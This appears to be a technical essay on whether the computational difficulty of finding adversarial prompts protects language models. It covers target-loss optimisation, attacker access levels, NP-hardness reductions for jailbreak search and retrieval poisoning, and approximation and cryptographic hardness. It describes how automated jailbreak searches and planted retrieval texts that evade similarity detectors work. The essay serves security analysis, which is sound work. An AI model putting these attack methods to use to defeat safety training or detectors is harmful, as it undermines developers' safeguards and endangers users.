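# Does the Difficulty of Searching for Adversarial Prompts Protect Language Models?

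## The search problem and the argument that its difficulty gives security

An adversarial prompt is an input that makes a language model do what its developers trained it not to do, such as answer a request it would normally refuse. People write some of these prompts by hand, in ordinary prose, trying one framing after another. Computers find others by automatic search, and these often look like gibberish. There are far too many possible strings for any computer to check one by one, so one could argue that the difficulty of the search protects the model, much as the difficulty of guessing a key protects an encrypted file. Whether this argument is right depends on exactly what the attacker has to find, which requires some definitions.

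### Tokens, embeddings and the target loss

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary V. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025).

The model then looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. The embeddings form a matrix with one row per token, and in Llama 3.1 405B each row holds 16,384 numbers. The look-up can also be written as multiplying this matrix by a one-hot vector. That vector has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 at the chosen token's number and 0 everywhere else, so the multiplication picks out that token's row. Writing the look-up this way represents the choice of a token as a vector,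 and one can then ask what happens if the entries are 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 1 and 0.

The model would accept such a blend if someone could feed it in. In the standard terms, used in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a hard prompt consists of real tokens, while a soft prompt is a sequence of vectors that replace token embeddings and need not match any token. Someone typing into a chat window can send only hard prompts.

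From its input the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it, and repeats. To turn an attack into an optimisation problem, the attacker chooses an output y, made of tokens y₁ to yₘ, and asks how probable the model makes it. The attacker's string s sits inside a longer input, because a chatbot puts its own instructions before the user's message and a marker after it. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, point out that this makes the attack considerably harder, since the attacker does not control the last tokens before the reply. Write c(s) for the whole input with s in place. The target loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of y:

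L(s) = −log p(y | c(s)) = −[log p(y₁ | c(s)) + log p(y₂ | c(s), y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | c(s), y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)]

If the model gives three target tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 in turn, the whole target has probability 0.36 and the loss is about 1.02. The target appears about 90% of the time at a loss of 0.1 and about once in 22,000 tries at a loss of 10.

The search is then to minimise L(s) over all s in Vⁿ, the set of strings of n tokens. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) posed it in essentially this form. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) gives a more general version, in which the attacker may add up the loss over many requests to find one string that works for all of them. The attacker may also restrict the strings in any way, for instance to a smaller vocabulary.

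The target loss is a proxy for what the attacker wants. The target is usually only the opening of a reply, because a model that has begun to comply tends to continue, as Carlini and colleagues and Zou and colleagues both observed. There are exceptions. In one test by Carlini and colleagues, a model produced an abusive phrase as the attack intended, but then added that it was kidding.

### The number of strings, and why images are different

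With n positions and a vocabulary of |V| tokens, there are |V|ⁿ possible strings. For 20 positions and a vocabulary of 100,000, that is (10⁵)²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ strings. A machine that had tested a billion billion strings a second since the Big Bang, some 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds ago, would have tested about 4 × 10³⁵ of them, or roughly one in 10⁶⁴. Each additional position multiplies the number of strings by 100,000.

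Any difficulty in the search comes from the size of the space together with the interaction between tokens. If each token's effect on the loss were independent of the other tokens, the attacker could choose the best token for each position separately, and would be certain to find the optimum in 20 × 100,000 = 2 million evaluations. But language models combine information from different positions through a mechanism called attention, which makes the effect of one token depend on the others. A token that lowers the loss beside one neighbour may therefore raise it beside another.

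Images make a useful comparison, because an image also has an astronomical number of possible versions and yet attacks on image classifiers are cheap. A pixel can change by a little. (Strictly, computers store pixel values in steps, but the steps are fine enough to ignore for most purposes.) The attacker computes the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes as each pixel changes, and relies on the approximation

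f(a + Δ) ≈ f(a) + Δ · ∇f(a)

which is accurate when the change Δ is small. One gradient therefore gives a good direction for every pixel at once. The attacker nudges them all and, if necessary, repeats. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes image attacks as having "the advantage of a continuous domain", to which gradient methods apply directly.

Text cannot be changed in arbitrarily small steps, because tokens are discrete. An attacker can still compute a gradient with respect to the one-hot entries, which estimates the effect of swapping each token for any other. But a swap may move the embedding a long way, and Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) note in *Functional Homotopy* that the estimate is less accurate over such distances. Following the gradient in small steps does not directly help, because the steps lead to vectors that match no token. Allowing those vectors gives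 an easier problem, called a relaxation, whose solution may not be text.

### Deciding, finding and optimising

"Solving" the search can mean three things. The first is deciding whether any string of the permitted length has a loss of at most some threshold α. Yu and colleagues define this decision problem for a fixed model and a set of questions with desired answers. They cap the length of the prompt at a polynomial in the length of the answers, reasoning that longer prompts would be impractical.

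A second task is to produce a string whose loss is at most α, which is low enough to cause the unwanted behaviour whether or not a better string exists. Such a string is a sufficient attack, and finding one is the attacker's actual task. Wang and colleagues make the same point when they set up their method, which stops once the loss reaches a chosen threshold.

The most demanding task is to find the string with the lowest loss. Anyone who could do that could also do the other two tasks, by computing that string's loss and comparing it with α. A near-optimal attack has a loss close to, but not at, the lowest possible.

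A string can be far from optimal and still be good enough for an attack. Suppose the best 20-token string has a loss of 0.1, and the attacker has found one with a loss of 3. The attacker's string produces the target only 5% of the time, compared with 90% for the best string. But if the attacker can send it a hundred times, and the tries are independent, the probability that the target appears at least once is above 99%. The loss an attacker needs to reach therefore depends on the attacker's circumstances as well as on the model.

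Finding an adversarial prompt is also a different problem from deciding whether one exists, and the difference matters when interpreting experiments. A successful attack settles the decision problem, because the string it finds proves that an adversarial prompt exists. A failed search leaves the question open because, as Carlini and colleagues note, either the model is robust or the attack was too weak to find a prompt that does exist.

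### What the attacker can see

How an attacker searches for adversarial prompts depends on their access to the model. NIST defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and a black-box attack as one in which the attacker has little or no knowledge of it but may be able to send queries and see the results. For prompt search, the important difference is whether the attacker has the model's weights, the numbers set during training, which let them compute gradients. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has the weights, while a customer of a commercial chatbot does not.

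Some black-box interfaces return probabilities along with the text, which an attacker can use to compute or estimate the target loss. Others return only text, so the attacker cannot measure that loss. *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025) describes the usual substitutes. Attackers optimise a prompt on a model of their own and hope that it also works on the target, or they have another language model score each attempt. NIST uses the term "gray-box" for the range between white-box and black-box access, where the attacker knows some parts of the system and not others.

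Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) argued in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that developers should concentrate on the gray-box case and treat white-box robustness as an aspiration, partly because someone who has the weights doesn't need an adversarial prompt and can retrain the model until it stops refusing. Whether search is hard therefore matters most for models that users can reach only through an interface, although researchers do much of their testing on open models.

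### The security argument

Written out, the argument that the difficulty of the search gives security has four premises.

1. **Attackers must solve this search.** Training has made plain requests fail, so to get the unwanted behaviour an attacker has to find a string of tokens that brings the target loss down far enough.
2. **The search is computationally hard.** The space is too large to enumerate, and no fast method is known that always finds the best string; theorists have proved general versions of the problem NP-hard.
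3. **The hardness applies to the models and thresholds that attackers face.** It holds for the trained models that companies deploy, and for finding a sufficient attack on them, and is not confined to specially built models or to the very best string.
4. **No cheaper route exists.** Attackers cannot get the same behaviour for less effort by some means that avoids the search.

If all four premises hold, the difficulty of the search is a safety margin. The attacker's work factor, meaning the computation, queries or money needed to succeed with a given probability, is then high, and a developer could in principle compare it with the resources a realistic attacker has. The argument fails if any one premise is false, for example if attackers can bypass the search.

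### Why the argument appeals

The argument is attractive partly because cryptography already works this way. Someone with unlimited computing power could break most encryption in daily use, but people rely on it because nobody has that much. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, asked whether machine learning could be protected in the same way, so that adversarial inputs might exist but no attacker with realistic resources could find them. They built a classification task with this property. Each input carries a digital signature, a short code that is easy to check and infeasible to forge, and the classifier rejects any input whose signature does not match. An attacker who alters the input must forge a signature for the altered version, which is possible by exhaustive search with unlimited computation but not with realistic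 computation, provided that standard cryptographic assumptions hold. They left open whether practical tasks such as recognising images allow anything similar, though they thought the exponential number of ways to tamper with a large input was a reason for hope.

Early experiments on language models also suggested that the search is hard. Carlini and colleagues took two of the strongest text attacks of the time, ARCA and GBDA, and let them change up to 30 tokens of a conversation to make a model produce a toxic phrase. Against Vicuna, a chat model with safety training, ARCA succeeded in 6% to 8% of cases, depending on where the tokens went, and GBDA in at most 1%. The researchers then attacked models that accept images, adjusting the pixels by gradient descent, and succeeded every time.

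Carlini and colleagues also checked whether the text attacks were failing because no successful string existed. Working with GPT-2, a small older model, they first tried up to a million strings for each test and noted outputs that appeared only rarely. They then measured whether each attack could find a string that produced the rare output. Every test therefore had a solution, and brute force scored 100% by construction. ARCA solved 11.1% of the tests and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, the figures rose only to 30.6% and 9.5%. This is direct evidence that search is hard, because the strings existed and good optimisers mostly missed them. But Carlini and colleagues took the result as a sign that the attacks were weak, and conjectured that better ones would succeed. A month later Zou and colleagues reported that their greedy coordinate search did far better than GBDA and another gradient-based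 method, PEZ, neither of which produced a single exact match with its target outputs.

Jain and colleagues stated this hope most carefully a few months later. They noted that an attack on an image classifier can succeed with one gradient evaluation, while the text attacks of the day needed thousands of model evaluations and five to six orders of magnitude more computation. When the adversarial string also had to read as fluent text to pass a filter, the optimiser could not achieve both goals at once, though they would have expected it to do so easily in vision. They proposed measuring attackers by their computing budget, and listed as an open question whether one could prove a minimum budget for a successful attack, "thereby guaranteeing a level of safety based on computational complexity". They wrote that the weakness of text optimisers "may rapidly change in the future", or may not.

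Later papers repeat the contrast with images. *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) describes reliable automated attacks as challenging, mainly because language models take discrete tokens. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) attributes the ease of attacking vision models to their continuous inputs. Both papers also present new attacks.

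## What the NP-hardness proofs establish

The second premise of the security argument is that the search is computationally hard. Four papers from 2025 and 2026 support it with proofs that some version of the search is NP-hard. Two concern prompts for language models, and two concern texts that an attacker plants in a database for a model to retrieve. How much these proofs help a defender depends on what NP-hardness means and on what each proof treats as its input.

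### NP, reductions and NP-hardness

Complexity theory studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input. A problem in this sense is a family of questions, each called an instance. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time on inputs of size n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time.

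NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, although finding that proof may take far longer. Deciding whether a good enough prompt exists is in NP as long as the prompt's length has a polynomial cap. The proof is the prompt itself, which a computer can check by running the model and computing the loss.

A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time procedure that converts any instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. Anyone with a fast method for B then has a fast method for A, so B is at least as hard as A. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP.

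To prove a problem NP-hard, it is enough to reduce one known NP-complete problem to it, because every problem in NP already reduces to that one and reductions can be chained. The usual choice is 3-SAT, which Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, call the prototype from which theorists derive the others. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each containing three variables or negated variables. A clause holds if at least one of its three entries is true. The problem is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause holds.

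NP-hardness is an obstacle only if P differs from NP, which nobody has proved. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!*, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) give two reasons for believing that they differ. The first is that many people have looked for a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem without success. The second is that such an algorithm would make every problem in NP solvable in polynomial time. They find the second reason more compelling but note that it is not a proof.

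### A formula written as a prompt search

A small example shows how a logic puzzle becomes a search for a prompt. Take this formula with four variables and three clauses:

(X₁ or X₂ or not X₃) and (not X₁ or X₃ or X₄) and (not X₂ or not X₃ or not X₄)

Let the vocabulary consist of two tokens, 0 and 1, and let the prompt have four positions, one per variable. A 1 in the third position makes X₃ true and a 0 makes it false. The model now has to check the clauses. For each clause it adds up the three entries, counting xᵢ for Xᵢ and 1 − xᵢ for "not Xᵢ", and cuts the sum off at 1:

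c₁ = s(x₁ + x₂ + (1 − x₃)), c₂ = s((1 − x₁) + x₃ + x₄), c₃ = s((1 − x₂) + (1 − x₃) + (1 − x₄))

The function s is easy to build from ReLU, a standard component of neural networks that replaces negative numbers with 0. Setting s(z) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1) gives 0 when no entry is true and 1 when at least one is. The number of clauses that hold is then c₁ + c₂ + c₃.

To turn this count into a target loss, suppose the model chooses its next token from the target and one alternative. It scores the target at 10 times the number of clauses that hold and the alternative at 25, then converts the scores into probabilities in the usual way, by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. If all three clauses hold, the scores are 30 and 25, and the target has a probability of 99.3%. If only two hold, the scores are 20 and 25, and the target's probability is 0.7%.

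| Prompt | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ | Clauses that hold | Target loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.007 |
| 0 0 1 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5.007 |
| 1 0 0 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.007 |
| 1 0 1 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.007 |

A prompt with a loss below 1 exists exactly when the formula has a solution. The table also shows how interactions between tokens make the search difficult. Changing the third token from 0 to 1 makes the prompt fail when the first token is 0 and makes it succeed when the first token is 1. With four variables there are only 16 prompts to try, but with 300 there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰. An algorithm that quickly found good prompts for every network of this sort would also quickly solve every 3-SAT formula, and therefore every problem in NP.

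### The two theorems about prompts

The example follows the proof by Wang and colleagues, who showed that for any 3-SAT formula with k clauses there is a network with one hidden layer whose output reaches −k exactly when the formula has a solution. The network and the threshold are both part of the input. From this they conclude that "model-agnostic" input generation for language models is NP-hard. (Their appendix leaves out the minus sign in the loss, which would reverse the direction of the search, but flipping the sign of the network's output fixes this.)

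Wang and colleagues use "model-agnostic" to mean that they assume nothing about the model's architecture, not that their result holds for every model. Because they assume nothing, the allowed models include a network that checks a formula. Wang and colleagues argue that one could embed such a network in a language model, since nothing in the problem forbids it, but they don't construct such a model.

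Yu and colleagues proved a sharper result in September 2026. They studied the problem of deciding whether any hard prompt of the permitted length brings the average loss on a set of questions down to a threshold α, where the transformer (the type of network behind most language models) is part of the input. They proved that this problem is NP-complete, even with only one question, so finding the prompt with the lowest loss is NP-hard. They proved the same for the case where the prompt must make the model produce the desired answers exactly under greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next token.

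Their proof is also a reduction from 3-SAT, but it has to use the parts of a transformer. For a formula with N variables and M clauses, the vocabulary has one token for each variable and one for each clause. The question is the first clause's token, and the desired answer is the remaining clause tokens in order. After each clause token, the model gives a high probability to the correct next token only if the prompt satisfies that clause.

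The prompt encodes each variable's truth value by how often its token appears, and token order doesn't matter. Roughly, a variable is true if its token makes up at least 1/N of the text and false if the token is absent or very rare. An attention layer measures these frequencies by averaging the embeddings of all the tokens so far. As printed, the layer gives extra weight to the latest token, but making all its attention scores equal produces the average the proof needs. A prompt that expresses a solution repeats each true variable's token 3M times. This encoding can't express the all-true or all-false assignments, so the proof checks those two separately.

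The threshold in this construction is α = ln 2, or about 0.69, which corresponds to a 50% probability for the whole answer. If the prompt satisfies every clause, the answer is at least that probable. If one clause fails, some wrong token is at least as probable as the right one, so the answer's probability falls below 50%. A prompt that works half the time would satisfy an attacker, so the theorem covers sufficient attacks as well as optimal ones. Yu and colleagues restrict their results about the lowest loss to methods that find the global optimum, whereas most gradient-based methods find only a local one.

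Yu and colleagues describe their theorem as, to their knowledge, the first complexity result for hard prompts, but Wang and colleagues had published theirs more than a year earlier, at ICLR 2025. Yu and colleagues advance on that work by constructing an actual transformer, where Wang and colleagues argued informally from a simpler network, and by proving membership in NP.

### Two theorems about planted texts

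The other two proofs are about retrieval. Many systems let a language model search a collection of documents, or notes it stored during earlier conversations. An embedding model turns each text and the user's question into vectors, and the system retrieves the texts whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the question's vector. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. An attacker who plants a text wants it to score high enough to be retrieved. The attacker is again searching over strings of tokens, but with similarity as the objective instead of the target loss.

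*MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) studies an attacker who must also avoid a detector that flags texts with suspiciously high similarity. The attacker can make a limited number of token edits to a starting text, and the result must be similar enough to be retrieved but not similar enough to be flagged. Gowda argues that deciding whether this is possible is NP-hard, by a reduction from the closest vector problem. The task in that problem is to find the lattice point nearest to a given target, where a lattice is the grid of points produced by adding whole-number multiples of a set of basis vectors. In the reduction, each basis vector becomes the embedding of one token, and the embedding model adds up the vectors of the tokens in the text.

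The reduction does not work as written, because lattice points can use negative multiples of the basis vectors, which texts cannot produce. With the basis vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1), the target (0, 1) is itself a lattice point, since it equals the second vector minus the first. A text either contains a token or doesn't, so the attacker can reach only (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1), none of which is closer to the target than distance 1. Counting repeated tokens would allow larger multiples but still no negative ones. Gowda notes that the coefficients are limited to 0 and 1 and then concludes that the attacker's problem includes the closest vector problem, which doesn't follow. The closest vector problem also depends on distance, while cosine similarity ignores length. A vector that points in the same direction as the target but is ten times as long is far from it, yet their cosine similarity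 is 1.

None of this shows that the attacker's problem is easy. A proof could start instead from a hard problem whose solutions are themselves sets of items, and Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, use one. In the subset-sum problem one has a list of positive whole numbers a₁ to aₘ and a target s, and has to decide whether some of the numbers add up to exactly s. Chang and colleagues assume an additive embedding, in which a text's vector is the sum of its tokens' vectors. They give token i the vector (aᵢ, 0), the attacker's fixed text the vector (0, s), and the user's question the vector (s, s). If the attacker puts tokens with a total of u in front of the fixed text, the similarity to the question is

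g(u) = (u + s) / (√2 · √(u² + s²))

The similarity equals 1 when u = s. If u differs from s by 1 or more, the similarity is at most 1 − 1/(20s²). An attacker who could decide whether any text has a similarity above that threshold could therefore solve subset-sum.

This proof also has a gap, because an attacker can repeat a token while subset-sum allows each number only once. No subset of {3, 5} adds up to 6, but the attacker can reach 6 by using the token for 3 twice. The version of subset-sum that allows repeats is also NP-hard, so the theorem can probably be repaired.

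A more serious limitation is that the threshold is very close to perfect similarity (0.999995 for s = 100), while subset-sum is hard only when the numbers are enormous. For moderate s, one can list every total up to s that is reachable with the first number, then with the first two, and so on, which takes about m × s steps. Once s exceeds about 21 million, the threshold rounds to 1 in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic. Below that, the list method finishes quickly on an ordinary computer, so it can solve every instance of this construction whose threshold is distinguishable from 1 in that arithmetic.

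Loosening the threshold changes the problem completely. The formula for g gives the range of totals that the attacker can then use:

| Similarity required | Totals that are good enough |
|---|---|
| above 1 − 1/(20s²) | exactly s |
| 0.999 | 0.91s to 1.09s |
| 0.99 | 0.75s to 1.33s |
| 0.9 | 0.35s to 2.9s |
| 0.78 | 0.11s to 9.1s |

The problem is already easy at a threshold of 0.99. The acceptable range is 0.58s wide, so adding a number no larger than 0.58s can't take the total from below the range to above it. The attacker can add these small numbers one at a time and will land in the range if there are enough of them to reach it. At most two larger numbers fit below the top of the range, so the attacker only needs to try each of them alone and in pairs, then add small numbers. The work grows only with about the square of the number of tokens. A similar method works for any fixed threshold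 below 1, although there are more combinations of large numbers to try as the range narrows.

Real thresholds are well below 1. In one of Gowda's experiments, the system retrieved a planted text every time at a similarity of about 0.78. Chang and colleagues use their hardness result to justify aiming for a text within some margin ε of the best one. They then prove that their search method reaches that margin with high probability, provided that the score is a sum of separate contributions from each position. That assumption is generous because it ignores interactions between tokens, but real attackers also aim for a text that is good enough. NP-hardness leaves open whether it is hard to come close to the best text, which is a question about approximation, and whether typical instances are hard, which is a question about average-case hardness.

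### Each proof builds its own model

All four proofs turn each instance of a hard problem into its own model (or embedding model), for which a good enough string exists exactly when the instance has a solution. In Wang and colleagues' proof, the formula determines the network's weights. In Yu and colleagues' proof, it determines the vocabulary, the embeddings, the transformer's weights, the question and the answer. Gowda uses the lattice's basis vectors as token embeddings, and Chang and colleagues do the same with the numbers of the subset-sum problem.

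The third premise of the security argument is that finding a sufficient attack is hard for a particular model that already exists, such as the one behind a company's chatbot. A statement of the form "for every formula there is a model" doesn't imply anything about that particular model.

The transformer is part of the problem's input, though the papers' wording can hide this. Yu and colleagues call the transformer fixed, but they mean that its weights stay the same during the search for a prompt, unlike in methods that retrain the model. Their result about greedy decoding begins "For any transformer", which taken literally would make the problem NP-complete for each transformer separately. The proof doesn't establish that, and it can't be true, because once the transformer, the questions, the answers and the length limit are all fixed, only a single instance remains, and its answer is either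 yes or no.

The same holds for a real chatbot, even if an attacker has many requests and targets in mind. A real model has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum context length, so it can process only finitely many requests, targets and prompts. In principle, one could work out the best prompt for every request and target in advance and store the results in a table. An algorithm that looks up the answer there takes constant time, which is the best possible growth rate.

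Nobody could build this table, since it would have far more entries than there are atoms in the universe. The table doesn't show that attacks are easy, because a fixed problem can still be out of reach of every existing computer. But NP-hardness describes how difficulty grows with the size of a problem, so it doesn't apply to a problem of fixed size. Theorists can likewise prove that chess becomes hard on larger and larger boards without learning how hard it is on the ordinary one. Showing that a particular model is hard to attack requires an estimate of the actual number of steps, which the four proofs don't supply.

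The finiteness objection would not apply to a model with an unlimited context. The formula could then be part of the request, and attackers of a single model that can check assignments would have to satisfy a different formula each time. None of the four papers proves a theorem of this kind. Such a theorem would also be of limited use to a defender, because the hardness would come from requests that contain a formula, and an attacker who wants help with something harmful has no reason to include one.

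Large models have room for the constructions, which is the best argument that the theorems are relevant to them. Yu and colleagues use embeddings with 4(N + M) numbers, where N and M are the numbers of variables and clauses in the formula. Llama 3.1 405B has embeddings with 16,384 numbers, so a model of that width could hold a formula with 4,096 variables and clauses in total. They also note that their proof needs only one simple attention layer and extends to any class of models that can imitate their transformers at a reasonable size. Realistic architectures therefore plausibly include models that are hard to attack. But developers train models to predict text and follow instructions, and no one has given a reason to think that such training produces a formula checker that an attacker would have to get past.

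If P and NP differ, the theorems do rule out a polynomial-time method that finds the best prompt for every possible transformer. Wang and colleagues concluded from this that an efficient method would probably have to exploit the particular structure of the problem, and they designed an attack that uses the way developers train models to refuse.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and its refutation

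NP-hardness also leaves open how slow the search has to be. If P and NP differ, the running time must grow faster than any polynomial, but it could still grow much more slowly than an exponential. Theorists have filled this gap with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. The hypothesis is that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs time 2^(cn).

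This would have strengthened the security argument considerably. In the worked example, each variable takes up one position in the prompt, so under the Exponential Time Hypothesis the worst-case time to find a good prompt for such networks would grow exponentially with the prompt's length. Each additional token would multiply the attacker's work by some factor. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which covers formulas with longer clauses, would have meant that for some of these networks no method is much faster than trying every prompt.

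Both hypotheses are false. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a refutation, together with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Fortnow and Gasarch report that Anthropic then released a paper of its own, and that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted proofs designed to be simpler. OpenAI's algorithm decides whether a formula with n variables and m clauses has a solution, for any fixed clause length, in time

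(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))

Whatever constant factor the O( ) notation hides, the exponent grows more slowly than n, because log log n / √(log n) eventually shrinks towards zero. This refutes the hypothesis. Any argument that an attacker needs exponential time therefore fails if it relies on either hypothesis. Its conclusion could still be true, but supporting it would require a different argument.

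The refutation helps attackers very little. Using natural logarithms and ignoring the hidden constant, the factor that multiplies n in the exponent is about 0.71 for a million variables and still 0.36 for 10¹⁰⁰ variables. In *Another Step Towards Optiland*, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) predict that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, an established technique for solving such formulas in practice.

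The algorithm would do even worse on a real language model, because one would first have to write the model's whole computation as a formula, with variables for the intermediate results as well as for the prompt. Choosing 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 amounts to about 332 yes-or-no choices, so brute force takes around 2³³² steps. The formula for a model with billions of weights would have billions of variables, so the algorithm's exponent, though slightly smaller than the number of variables, would still be far larger than 332.

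The NP-hardness proofs don't depend on either hypothesis, and the new algorithm is still far from polynomial. P versus NP remains open, as Fortnow and Gasarch noted in November 2026. They also wrote that, apart from breaking codes, they were running out of real-world problems that still needed P to equal NP. Although 3-SAT is NP-complete, existing solvers already handle many large formulas from practical applications, because these are often much easier than the worst ones.

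## Which kinds of hardness can protect a system

NP-hardness concerns only the worst instances, so a developer who wants to rely on hardness needs a stronger form of it. Theorists distinguish four kinds of hardness, which would have different consequences for prompt search. "Efficient" here means running in polynomial time.

| Kind of hardness | General meaning | Meaning for prompt search |
|---|---|---|
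| Worst-case | Every efficient algorithm fails on some instances | Every efficient attack fails on some models |
| Of approximation | Every efficient algorithm fails on some instances, even if it only has to come close to the best solution | Some models have an excellent adversarial prompt, but the attack finds only useless ones |
| Average-case | Every efficient algorithm fails on most instances from some random source | Every efficient attack fails on most models that a given training procedure produces |
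| Cryptographic | Average-case hardness, plus a way to generate hard instances together with their solutions | A developer can produce models on which every efficient attack almost certainly fails |

The reductions to prompt search show only that it is hard in the worst case, so almost every instance could be easy. If one model in a million contained a formula checker and the rest had no defence, prompt search would still be NP-hard.

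### How close to the best is close enough

3-SAT shows how sharp the boundary between easy and hard approximation can be. Suppose that each clause contains three distinct variables. Only one of the eight ways to set those variables makes the clause fail, so a random assignment satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average. A simple procedure always does at least this well by setting the variables one at a time, each time picking the value that leaves the higher expected number of satisfied clauses.

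Håstad proved in *Some Optimal Inapproximability Results* that it is NP-hard to do better than 7/8. The lecture slides *Approximation of constraint satisfaction problems* state the strongest form of the theorem, which is that for any ε > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which no assignment satisfies more than 7/8 + ε of the clauses. An efficient method that always beat 7/8 by some fixed margin on satisfiable formulas could distinguish the two kinds of formula.

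Suppose the formula-checking model from the previous section has 1,000 clauses, and it gives the target a score equal to the number of clauses the prompt satisfies and the alternative a fixed score. An attacker using the simple procedure finds a prompt that satisfies at least 875 clauses. A prompt that satisfies exactly 875 produces the target 99.3% of the time if the alternative's score is 870, but only 0.005% of the time, with a loss of about 10, if that score is 885. In both cases, a prompt that satisfied every clause would have a loss of almost zero.

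Finding the best prompt is NP-hard for both kinds of model, but only the higher threshold stops the attacker. For growing formulas with a threshold of 88.5% of the clauses, it is NP-hard to find a prompt that gives even a 50% chance of the target on every model that has a perfect prompt. With a threshold of 87%, a few lines of code can find a successful prompt. Even if the best prompt is hard to find, we can't tell whether a successful attack is also hard to find unless we know how good the attack has to be and how well easy methods do.

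A theorem with a single threshold has a related weakness. The proof by Yu and colleagues sets the threshold at a 50% chance of the desired answer, so it leaves open how hard it is to find a prompt that works 49% of the time. For an attacker who can make 500 independent tries, 1% would be enough. A defender would want a theorem with a wide gap, such as one showing that it is hard to distinguish models on which some prompt usually works from models on which every prompt fails a million times in a row. Håstad's theorem gives such a gap for formula checkers, though this gap, too, exists because someone designed the model to have it. With 1,000 clauses and a bar of 950, a prompt that satisfies 885 clauses has a loss of 65 and would produce the target about once in 10²⁸ tries.

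### What cryptographers have that model developers lack

A digital signature scheme includes a key generator, which produces a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking the signatures. Each run creates a new hard problem, which is to forge a signature that the public key accepts. The secret key makes this problem easy for its owner. Training a language model also creates a new problem, which is to find prompts that successfully attack the model. But nobody has shown that this problem is usually hard, and the developer has no secret list of the prompts that would succeed.

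Signature schemes also have a security parameter, such as key length, and increasing it raises the attacker's work much faster than the user's. Suppose that the best attack is to try every key and that the user's work grows with the cube of the key length. Lengthening the key from 128 to 256 bits then multiplies the user's work by 8 and the attacker's by about 3 × 10³⁸.

Prompt length doesn't work as a security parameter, even though the number of possible strings grows exponentially with it. An attacker who may send up to 40 tokens may also send 20, so raising the limit never makes the task harder, and it may allow better prompts. Model size doesn't obviously work either. A larger model increases the compute needed for each of the attacker's tries, but it increases the developer's compute by a similar factor. Experiments are needed to determine whether it also increases the number of tries.

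Finally, cryptographers state their assumptions precisely and then spend years trying to break them. For example, they studied lattice problems extensively when standards bodies were choosing encryption methods to withstand quantum computers. One could state a comparable assumption for a chatbot by specifying a training procedure, a set of requests, a budget and a maximum probability of success. Anyone who found a successful prompt within the budget could help refute it. But developers often replace their models, and each new model would need to be tested again.

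### The case for hardness as a defence

Garg and colleagues give the best reason to think that hardness could still help. They start with any classifier that errs on a fraction α of ordinary inputs, but that an attacker can fool on a much larger fraction β by changing a few symbols. They then attach a signature to each input and have the classifier check it. They prove that an attacker with polynomial resources now succeeds on at most about α of the inputs, while an attacker with unlimited resources still succeeds on at least β if allowed a few more changes to forge the signature.

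The proof requires signatures much shorter than the input. Such signatures exist if there are one-way functions that are easy to compute but take exponential time to invert. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't rule out these functions, because the formula for inverting one needs extra variables for intermediate results, as the formula for a language model does. If the function takes about n log n steps on n input bits, the new algorithm is slower than trying every input once n is large enough.

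Garg and colleagues' classifier works only against attackers who can make a limited number of changes to an input. Each input contains its own verification key, encoded so that replacing it would take many changes. An attacker who could make unlimited changes could generate a new pair of keys, insert the new verification key and sign anything. Chatbot users write the whole message themselves, so an attacker has no original to stay close to, and the protection disappears. A service could accept only messages signed by someone it trusts, but then it could no longer answer the public's own questions.

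They also proved a converse, which rules out worst-case hardness as a sufficient basis for this kind of defence. If attackers with polynomial resources succeed noticeably less often than unlimited attackers, then some NP problem is hard on average. The proof turns machine learning into a generator of puzzles:

1. Train a classifier and draw a test input.
2. Write the statement "some small change to this input fools this classifier" as a logical formula.
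3. Combine many such formulas, which amplifies the difference between the two kinds of attacker until almost every puzzle has a solution and efficient solvers almost never find it.

The same steps should work for prompts, since a computer can check a prompt by running the model. The difficulty of search would therefore protect chatbots in the cryptographic sense only if training runs produced puzzles that are hard on average, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Garg and colleagues left open whether such puzzles would also yield one-way functions, which are the basis of most cryptography.

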